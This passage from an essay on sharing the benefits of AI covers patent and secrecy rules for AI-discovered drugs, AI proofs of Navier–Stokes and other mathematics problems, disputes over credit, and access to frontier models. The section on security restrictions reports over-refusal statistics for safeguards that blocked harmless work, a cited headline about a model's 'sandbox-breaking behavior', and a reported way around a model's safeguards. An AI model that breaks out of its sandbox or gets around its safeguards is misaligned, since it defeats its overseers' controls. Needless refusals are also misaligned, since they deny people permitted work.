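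An AI company can also make discoveries itself. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) announced that Anthropic had begun its own drug research, including work on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Anthropic had bought Mithril Medicine, whose founder ran it alone and used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. 龙 reports in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* that human trials could start in late 2028 at the earliest. Ellis-Taitt (2026) cites an investor in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* who expects a frontier AI company to buy a whole drug company in 2027. The terms that give output to customers would not limit what an AI company could earn from its own drugs.

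### One molecule, three outcomes

In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory's AI model finds a cure, and the laboratory patents the molecule and licenses it to a drug maker. Its legal right to do so depends on what its chemist contributed.

#### A person contributes enough for a patent

Suppose the model proposes a molecule that would damage the liver. The chemist works out which part of the molecule would cause the damage and designs a replacement. She has conceived the final molecule, so she is an inventor, and the university owns the patent through her contract.

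The patent office publishes the application, usually after 18 months, so other chemists can learn from it. But the drug maker can charge a high price until the patent expires. OpenAI says it takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average to go from identifying a drug's target in the body to American approval. If the university applies for its patent two years into that period, 7 to 12 years of protection remain after approval, and American law can restore up to five years of the time lost.

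#### No person does, and the laboratory publishes

Suppose an AI model supplies a finished molecule, the chemist using it admits that she added nothing, and her laboratory puts the structure online. Nobody can then patent the molecule, and any company in the world may make it.

A drug discovered by an AI model must be tested before patients can get it. About 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). Suppose the trials cost $200 million, have a 10 percent chance of success, and would lead to a drug worth $10 billion to patients. The expected benefit is $1 billion, so the trials are well worth paying for. But a company would need to earn at least $2 billion from a success to break even on average. If competitors can sell copies as soon as regulators approve the drug, its price will fall close to the cost of making it, and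 the company will earn much less than $2 billion.

Even an unpatented drug has some protection. For five years after the US approves a drug with a new active ingredient, competitors generally cannot get a copy approved by relying on the first company's trial results. If the drug earned $500 million a year, the company would make $2.5 billion over those five years and the trials would go ahead, but at $300 million a year it would make only $1.5 billion and they would not. A company might also patent a new way of making or using the drug if one of its own scientists thought of it, although competitors could look for ways around the patent.

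Otherwise a government or charity has to pay. An American charity funded the huge trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in 1954, and nobody patented the vaccine. Mahajan and Trefethen, who work for OpenAI's charitable foundation, see the same problem with scientific data. They write that some datasets of great public value may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to fund them. The foundation is giving more than $125 million for such data, but good data cannot replace a trial.

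#### No person does, and the laboratory keeps it secret

The laboratory could instead keep the molecule secret. Trade secret law protects valuable information for as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to hide it. It requires no inventor, so it applies even if a machine found the molecule. The holder can sue a thief or an employee who leaks the secret, but not someone who discovers the same thing independently.

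Secrecy is a poor substitute for a patent once the drug is on sale, because competitors can buy a pill and analyse it. It works much better for things customers never see, such as a cheaper way to make the drug. Secrecy is also risky when many people can use similar models, since a rival might find the same molecule within months and publish it.

Before the drug is on sale, though, secrecy can keep it from the public more completely than a patent would. The laboratory might sell the secret to a company that already makes a profitable treatment for the same disease and doesn't want a new drug to reduce its sales. If that company never tests the molecule, patients won't get the drug, and governments and charities can't pay for trials because they don't know it exists.

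## Who benefited when AI models solved open problems in mathematics?

Anyone can use a published theorem for free, whereas a laboratory can keep a molecule secret or charge for it. So if publishing what AI finds is enough to satisfy everyone's claim to benefit, it should work best in mathematics. In 2026, AI models solved some of the field's most famous open problems, and OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems for free.

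### The race to solve Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for the answer.

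Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent almost a year on closely related problems. They worked together privately, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates their breakthrough to 15 August. They showed that a flow pushed by a smooth outside force can break down under the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. Their method came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain whose strategy, according to Quanta Magazine, was radically different from what most others were trying.

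OpenAI gives its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set the model to work on all the problems still open. Groups of agents shared the work. These were copies of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the Internet and message each other. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in which no outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

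A group of about 10,000 agents found the answer on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. They proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes alone took about 130 billion tokens, which would have cost $6.5 million. Few mathematics departments could spend that much on one problem in four days.

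### The dispute over drafts and credit

On 6 September OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI says it believed the two had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it offered to publish at the same time and acknowledge that they were first. It then learned that they had solved only the Euler problem with an outside force.

Buckmaster describes a much less friendly conversation. Mills reports that he alleged Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to make this public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Willison writes that OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish first, or to let him write the paper about OpenAI's result, but would not invite Alpöge to be a co-author. Buckmaster declined. He and Alpöge rushed to publish their results, and he apologised for how badly written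 some of the papers were.

Buckmaster also wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. He says OpenAI did not answer that question, but told him that the model did not look up user data. He was also suspicious because OpenAI's proof used an outside force, and he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone of anything.

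OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It also pointed out that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. Sam Altman said the same and admitted that OpenAI had started work on the problem because of the rumour, writing, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

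The shared approach is weak evidence that OpenAI copied anything. OpenAI says it gave every official version of the problem to separate groups of agents, including the versions with an outside force. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy was also already in the literature, so the agents could have found it by reading. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proof follows a closely related strategy and that OpenAI's paper cites the two mathematicians. But outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training data, so they have to take its word about the drafts.

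Both sides agree about the rumour, which was valuable even if OpenAI never saw a draft. Suppose a company thinks a famous proof would bring it $50 million in publicity, and an attempt costs $6.5 million. If it puts the chance of success at 2 percent, the expected publicity is worth only $1 million, so it will not try. If it then hears that someone else has succeeded with similar tools and raises its estimate to 30 percent, the expected publicity is worth $15 million. Willison compares this to computer security, where the rumour of a flaw can now be enough for other people's agents to find it.

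The case also shows what can be owed for shared knowledge when the contributors are alive and easy to name. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI has said it will not claim the $1 million prize, and it recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem. These four people could reasonably demand mostly recognition, and it would be no use to them if OpenAI credited humanity in general instead.

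### Hundreds of results at once

Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that OpenAI annoyed some mathematicians in August by releasing ten AI-generated results in a way that experts called research misconduct. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. It published a much larger set of results on 6 October.

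The count of what was in the October release comes from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), the number of papers with Lean proofs from Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), and the estimate of computing time from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

| | October release |
|---|---|
| **Problems attempted** | About 4,000 |
| **Problems with results** | 372, in 722 papers |
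| **Fully solved** | 63 percent, or about 234 problems |
| **Solved in special cases** | Another 27 percent, or about 100 problems |
| **Machine-checked in Lean** | 300 of 719 papers, or 42 percent |
| **Published with prompts** | 10 |
| **Average computing per result** | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro |

Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. Even the higher figure is a tiny fraction of the cost of Navier–Stokes.

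One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part greater than 7/8, and nobody had previously excluded a whole strip. Leech and colleagues write that the October result had already led to further work, and that four other papers in the release cite it. They rate the result's practical value as "none". It removes randomness from some algorithms, but the randomized versions are already fast.

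OpenAI did not release the model with the results, though it said it was working to do so responsibly. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had also disclosed almost nothing about its methods, and he listed the model's architecture, training and failure rate as undisclosed. He was right about the architecture and training, but OpenAI did publish how many problems it had attempted, and the model got a result on about one in eleven.

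Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI waited eight days, compared with three for Navier–Stokes, and published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The Hindustan Times still criticized the company in November, under the headline *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

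### What the mathematicians asked for

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. The signatories fear that this process will break down if companies produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them. They also complain that hurried announcements fail to cite earlier work.

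The declaration does not demand money, access to models or a share in the results. Its signatories ask mathematicians, companies and society to address these issues urgently, without specifying how. More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

One of those two responses is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, which also builds frontier models. He argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb fully. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) agrees that the companies' goals differ from those the medallists describe, but thinks the mathematical community's goals do too. The medallists say they nurture students and ideas "with great care", and Pachter replies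 that mathematicians have not.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made much more specific requests. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, who had declined to sign the medallists' declaration. OpenAI had approached some of the members about setting up an advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly, apart from the usual confidentiality requirements. They can advise companies but have no power over them.

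The group asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies, and published its advice on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). OpenAI says it drew on this advice for the October release, but it followed only some of it:

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use | Continued, saying such tests help it develop tools for science |
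| Put results in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was looking at alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten |
| Have a computer check the proofs where possible | Did so for 42 percent of the papers |
| Reveal how many similar problems the model failed to solve | Published figures on attempts |
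| Pay for work that helps people understand the results, and let independent bodies distribute the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

According to Сизов (2026) in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, AGMAI said the mathematical community should judge how well OpenAI had followed the recommendations.

Neither group says that mathematics belongs to humanity. The medallists come closest in describing a body of ideas built up over generations, some of which eventually become tools "understood and used by the whole population". This resembles Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's tree of knowledge, but the medallists do not conclude that everyone is owed a return. AGMAI's members want companies to pay for the work of understanding AI-generated proofs, and want mathematicians rather than companies to direct that work. This is a profession's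 claim, based on the burdens that the companies impose on it. The claim fits the fair play principle well, but it gives nothing directly to anyone outside mathematics.

### What remains scarce when proofs are free

Reading the papers takes far longer than computing the results. At three hours each, the 372 October results took about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needs two weeks to study one paper properly, reading all 719 would take one person about 30 years of working time. Somebody has to read them because some contain errors. By 8 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others.

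A Lean proof saves readers from checking whether a theorem is true, but it doesn't give them the idea behind it. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that human understanding was always the real product of mathematics, and that theorems are by-products. The mathematician David Bessis asked in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) what incentive anyone would have to make sense of a proof after the excitement of the announcement. The first person to prove a theorem has traditionally received most of the credit, so explaining a machine's proof may do little for a young mathematician's career.

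#### Careers and attention

Journals, conferences and hiring committees have relied on theorems as evidence of ability, and AI has made theorems much easier to produce. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded with experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that people can now easily write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, carry their authors' names, and must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

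Although anyone can copy a proof for free, authors compete for a limited number of conference places. The previous two conferences received about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November. If a conference had room for 200 papers, this increase would reduce its acceptance rate from 25 to 12 percent.

Universities face the same problem when they hire. Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theoretical computer scientists has urged hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which records the conclusions of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, recommends prioritizing training and funding for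 students and early-career researchers. It also calls for academic incentives to change as the value of different kinds of work shifts.

These reforms could protect careers without slowing AI down, because universities make their own hiring decisions. A department could reward someone who turns a 199-page machine proof into a course that students can follow. But reform will come too late for some people, such as a doctoral student who may have spent three years on a problem that a model has now solved for the price of a laptop.

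#### Knowing first

OpenAI announced on 21 September that it had solved more than 100 problems, but it published its large set of results 15 days later. Until then, its staff knew which problems had been solved and which methods had worked, while an outside mathematician could not tell from the announcement whether her own problem was among them. A two-week lead may bring only some credit in pure mathematics, but it could be worth a great deal of money if the result were a fast way to break a common form of encryption.

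Сизов (2026), in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, warns that an AI laboratory that sees a promising approach can spend tens of millions of dollars to finish before the people who found it, and that this will encourage researchers to keep their ideas secret. If mathematicians hide partial results for a year, others can't build on them during that time, and an AI company's free proofs might not make up for the loss. Nobody has yet measured whether mathematicians have become more secretive.

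#### The next result

Publishing a proof does not give others the ability to produce the next one. The ten prompts OpenAI released are of limited use to people who cannot run the same model. The European Mathematical Society celebrated the Navier–Stokes proof but calls this lack of access a "major problem" for open science. According to Capucci's (2026) summary of their advice, AGMAI's members think companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models.

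Mathematicians who can use the best models have an advantage over those who can't. *The AI dissenter viewpoint* points out that some people now spend months of labour on a problem while others spend money on tokens, and that a model may be strong in one research area and useless in the next. But mathematics was unequal long before AI, and an anonymous American mathematician argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (2026) that AI could open the field to people who never had the schools and teachers that lead to a research career. That is plausible, since a good model can explain a proof to a student in a town without a university, but the student would need access to the model as well as the proof.

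### Is a free proof enough?

Publishing a theorem is all its discoverer can do with it to benefit the public. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, let everyone read the proof and declined the prize. The Central Claim allows free release as a way of sharing, and mathematics has always benefited people in this way. Boole's logic eventually reached billions of people through computers, and hardly anyone thinks his heirs owed those people money as well.

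Gabriel and Kasirzadeh define a material benefit as something a person actually receives. For now, a fisherman in Malawi gains nothing from the zeta function result. He might gain decades later if another discovery builds on it, or he might never gain. The same would be true if a human had proved the theorem. The proof adds to humanity's shared knowledge, but it is hard to count as the "something significant" that each person is owed.

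OpenAI's gain is clearer. Its proofs advertised its models, and The Next Web points out that this is commercially valuable to a company preparing to go public. Mathematicians who can build on the results have also gained, much as inventors in other industries gained from AT&T's patents. AI could make the gains more uneven. If a frontier model can turn a new theorem into a better ultrasound scanner in a week, a free theorem is most valuable to whoever has the model, and a company that publishes its proofs gives up very little.

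Most of the mathematicians' complaints concern credit, careers and control, which the Central Claim does not entitle anyone to. A hospital patient is no worse off if Buckmaster gets less recognition than he deserves, but she could be worse off if people stop understanding new mathematics, because somebody has to notice that a theorem about waves is useful for scanning the body. Until recently, only people could do this. AI models may soon do it too, which would weaken the argument that the public needs mathematicians to understand every proof, but would also make the public more dependent on the companies that own the models.

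## Must access to the models be shared, or only what they find?

Publishing a proof gives everyone the answer to one question. Access to the model that found it would let people ask their own questions, such as why a particular crop is failing. Developers and governments can share that capability in several ways, which differ in who gains and who stays in charge:

| Form of sharing | Who gains? | Who still decides? | What else would a user in a poor country need? |
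|---|---|---|---|
| **Published results** | People who can apply the result, and those they serve | The developer, which chooses the questions | Training and equipment, or a company that turns the result into a product |
| **Paid access** | Customers, and those they serve | The developer and its government | Money, a device, electricity and an Internet connection |
| **Free or subsidised access** | The people a sponsor selects | The sponsor, which can end the offer | A place in the programme, a device, electricity and a connection |
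| **Open model weights** | Anyone who can run the model or pay a host to run it | Users, although the developer decides whether to publish the next model | Chips or a hosting service, and people who can adapt the model |
| **Public models and computing** | Usually residents of the country that pays | A government or public agency | A government that can afford it, or a foreign one that lets them in |

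Access to a model can depend more on infrastructure and language than on price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a nurse asks 40 questions a day, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, her clinic pays $1.92 a day, or about 5 cents a question. Many clinics could afford that, but they would also need a reliable connection and a model that works well in their patients' language. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore want investment in infrastructure, and they want developers to design applications with people whom markets have served badly.

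### When published results are enough

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which can take months or years to work out in a laboratory. The company published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2 in 2021. By July 2022, it and the European Bioinformatics Institute had put predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, in a free database. Google DeepMind says over three million researchers have used AlphaFold, more than a million of them in low- and middle-income countries.

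A database works well for sharing predicted protein structures because the list of known proteins is finite. A biologist in Kampala who wants the shape of a malaria protein can look it up without running the model.

AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. Chemists estimate that around 10⁶⁰ small molecules could in principle be drugs, so nobody can publish predictions for all of them in advance, and researchers need the model itself. But Google DeepMind set tighter terms for this model. At first it offered only a website for non-commercial use, limited to 10 predictions a day. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. In November 2024 the company released the code, but it gives the weights only to academics who apply, for non-commercial use. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses the technology to design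 drugs.

The restrictions did not protect Google DeepMind's lead for long. In the same month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a similar model that anyone may use for any purpose.

Published results can replace access to a model when many people have the same question, but they are a poor substitute when each person's question differs, as with most medical, legal and farming advice. Someone then has to run a model on each question, though this could be a clinic or an adviser rather than the person asking.

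### Free access for researchers

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that it would give 100,000 researchers free access to its frontier models. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the programme would start with 10,000 people that summer and grow to its full size through 2027. It is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research. Participants can invite up to four colleagues, who count towards the 100,000, and OpenAI does not train on their data by default.

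The world has roughly nine million researchers, so the programme will reach about 1 percent of them. Applicants must work at selected universities that do a lot of research, and the first institutions to get access included the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris. Researchers chosen this way are likely to use the models well, but the rules exclude a lecturer at a small teaching college in Malawi, who probably has fewer alternatives.

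Access to frontier models also depends on what the company has chosen to release. The ten mathematical results that OpenAI published in August came from a model that nobody outside the company could use. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000 at the prices of a public model, which many mathematics departments could have paid.

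### How far behind are open models?

Nobody has to apply for open weights, but the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimate the gap by checking how long ago the leading closed models reached the level of today's open ones. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from AISI, whose 2026 result appears in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026):

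| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| AISI, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The general gap in May was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. AISI found that open models were catching up in cybersecurity, but it based its comparison on 70 narrow tasks and warned that the results do not predict how future models will do. All these figures leave out the stronger models that companies have not released.

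A delay of a few months in getting the newest model hardly matters to a student learning algebra, but it matters much more to a drug company racing a competitor, or to a bank whose attackers have a newer model than its defenders.

Someone also has to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each taking up one byte, needs 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $25,000 per chip, that would cost $325,000. Most users would pay a hosting company, and since any company may host an open model, competition should keep the price low. Users could also run smaller models themselves. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

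### Public computing

Some governments give researchers computing power, which they can use to run or adapt open models. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource, which provides American researchers with computing time, data and models, partly donated by companies. Britain's £225 million Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 AI chips. India has made about 38,000 chips available to researchers and startups for around 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar.

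Public bodies can also build models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model they had trained on a public supercomputer using text in more than 1,000 languages. They published its weights and code, but it was much less capable than the best commercial models.

The largest AI companies have sites with hundreds of thousands of chips. A training run that takes 200,000 chips three months would take about nine years on Isambard-AI, even if its chips were just as fast. Public computers this size can support much research, but they cannot produce a frontier model. They also mainly serve residents of the countries that pay for them, so a researcher in Malawi would still depend on a foreign institution for access. A public shareholding in an AI company would not solve this either, since it could bring in money without giving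 anyone access to a model.

### A Frontier AI Collaborative

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies to help people whom the market neglects. The Collaborative would buy access to frontier models or pay for new ones, and then distribute them. The proposal is based partly on Gavi, an alliance that negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies to supply vaccines to poorer countries.

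Ho and colleagues gave three reasons why companies might not do this by themselves. Their models may lack the right languages or values, their prices may be too high, and they may restrict access to protect their secrets, which would prevent others from developing useful applications. A bulk buyer could address each of these problems in its contracts.

But Ho and colleagues doubted that their proposal would be the best way to help poor countries. People also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that can put AI to use, and a development agency might achieve more by paying for those directly. Sharing powerful models widely could also spread dangerous capabilities, so the Collaborative might have to exclude some countries, whose people would get nothing from it.

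No organisation appears to have taken on this role. Current AI, a partnership to support AI in the public interest, began at a summit in Paris in February 2025 with $400 million. A year later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a Global Fund on AI to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing, and set a target of $3 billion. Even if governments paid all of it, the fund would have only about $1.50 for each of the two billion people without Internet access.

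### The security objection

Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, an older, less capable model usually answers instead.

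Sharing a model's findings but not the model itself is a response to a real danger. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it or help a criminal break in. If everyone has the model, a criminal needs to find only one serious flaw that the hospital hasn't fixed.

The safeguards also block harmless work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said the safeguards affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average but would sometimes catch innocent requests (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In August it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 percent, though it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.2 then blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting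 and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If the newest safeguards are as strong as the previous ones, as Anthropic says, many of the requests it used to block were probably harmless.

Restricting a model delays attackers only until open models reach a similar level, several months later, but defenders can use that time to fix flaws. Suppose a new model could find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and approved defenders fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. After six months, about 260 would be left. If the developer had published the weights on the first day, attackers could have searched for all 1,000.

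However, a fix protects only people who install it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Someone with an old phone that no longer gets updates may even be worse off when defenders publish a fix, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw.

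The case for restriction is stronger in biology than in software. A software company can send out a fix within days, but developing a vaccine takes months at best, and health workers then have to deliver it to billions of people. Users can remove the safeguards from open weights, and no one can recall the copies. If a model would greatly help someone make a biological weapon, keeping its weights private probably serves humanity better than publishing them. The case for restriction is much weaker if a model is no more dangerous than those people can already download.

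### Benefit without a say

Restricting a model means someone has to decide who may use it. This worries people who value non-domination, the ideal that no one should have unchecked power over another, even if they never use it badly. The philosopher Philip Pettit defended this ideal in *Republicanism* (1997). In his view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could mistreat him at any time. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list non-domination among the arguments they did not develop, suggesting that wide access to technology could help stop some people from imposing their will on others.

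In June 2026, a US export order showed how dependent AI users can be. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic cut off every customer that day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people and that the government had not explained its concern in detail. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, but said that other public models could find the same software flaws.

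Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that some American organisations that run critical infrastructure had already regained access to Mythos. A power company in Ghana would have had to wait, even if it used the same vulnerable software, and its customers could not vote for the government that made the decision.

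Non-domination allows some restrictions on access. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Such a process would make that power less arbitrary, especially if foreign users could appeal.

Open weights would give users more independence, since the US government cannot switch off a copy running in Ghana. But users would still depend on others for chips and new models, and many of the leading open models come from a few Chinese companies that could stop publishing them. Open weights can also increase domination of another kind, because a criminal who uses an open model to shut down a hospital's computers has unchecked power over its patients.

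People rely on others for electricity too, and few of them want their own power station. Several suppliers, enforceable contracts and a regulator protect them better. Ho and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank as another possible template. The bank keeps a reserve of uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply and cannot buy fuel elsewhere. An AI equivalent could hold the weights of a capable model, with enough computing power to keep hospitals and other essential services running if a company or government cut them off.

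### What the Central Claim requires

The Central Claim does not give everyone a right to use a frontier model. A farmer who receives a better seed that a model helped design benefits materially without using the model. But if people can benefit only when someone runs a model for them, a developer that publishes discoveries and keeps the model to itself does not meet the claim. It could do so by serving clinics and schools at a price they can afford, without publishing the model's weights.

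The claim allows a developer to withhold a dangerous capability, but the developer still owes some other benefit to the people who go without it. For example, the developer of Mythos could use it to fix software that poor countries rely on and help people there install the fixes.

The claim leaves open who should approve users or be able to cut them off. A free service for everyone on Earth would satisfy it for as long as the service lasted, even if one company could end it without notice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's human rights argument is more demanding, because it includes a right to enjoy essential goods *reliably*. If a hospital's patients depend on a model for basic health care, whoever controls the model should give the hospital notice and a workable substitute before shutting it off. That would protect the patients' care, but it would not give them a vote on who may use Mythos.

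## How could the money reach everyone, and who would hold it for them?

A company can also satisfy the Central Claim by giving people money, which helps those who have no use for an AI model. But somebody has to promise the money, hold it and decide who gets it. Researchers, politicians, the United Nations and AI companies have proposed ways to do this.

### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. The amount would depend on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profits within its bracket:

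| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The payment for that year works out as follows:

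1. The first $268 billion of profit is below the 0.1 percent threshold, so the company owes nothing on it.
2. The next $2.412 trillion takes the company up to 1 percent of world output. At a rate of 1 percent, it owes $24.12 billion.
3. The remaining $2.32 trillion falls in the 20 percent bracket, so it owes $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of the company's profit. Shared equally among 10 billion people, it would come to about $49 each.

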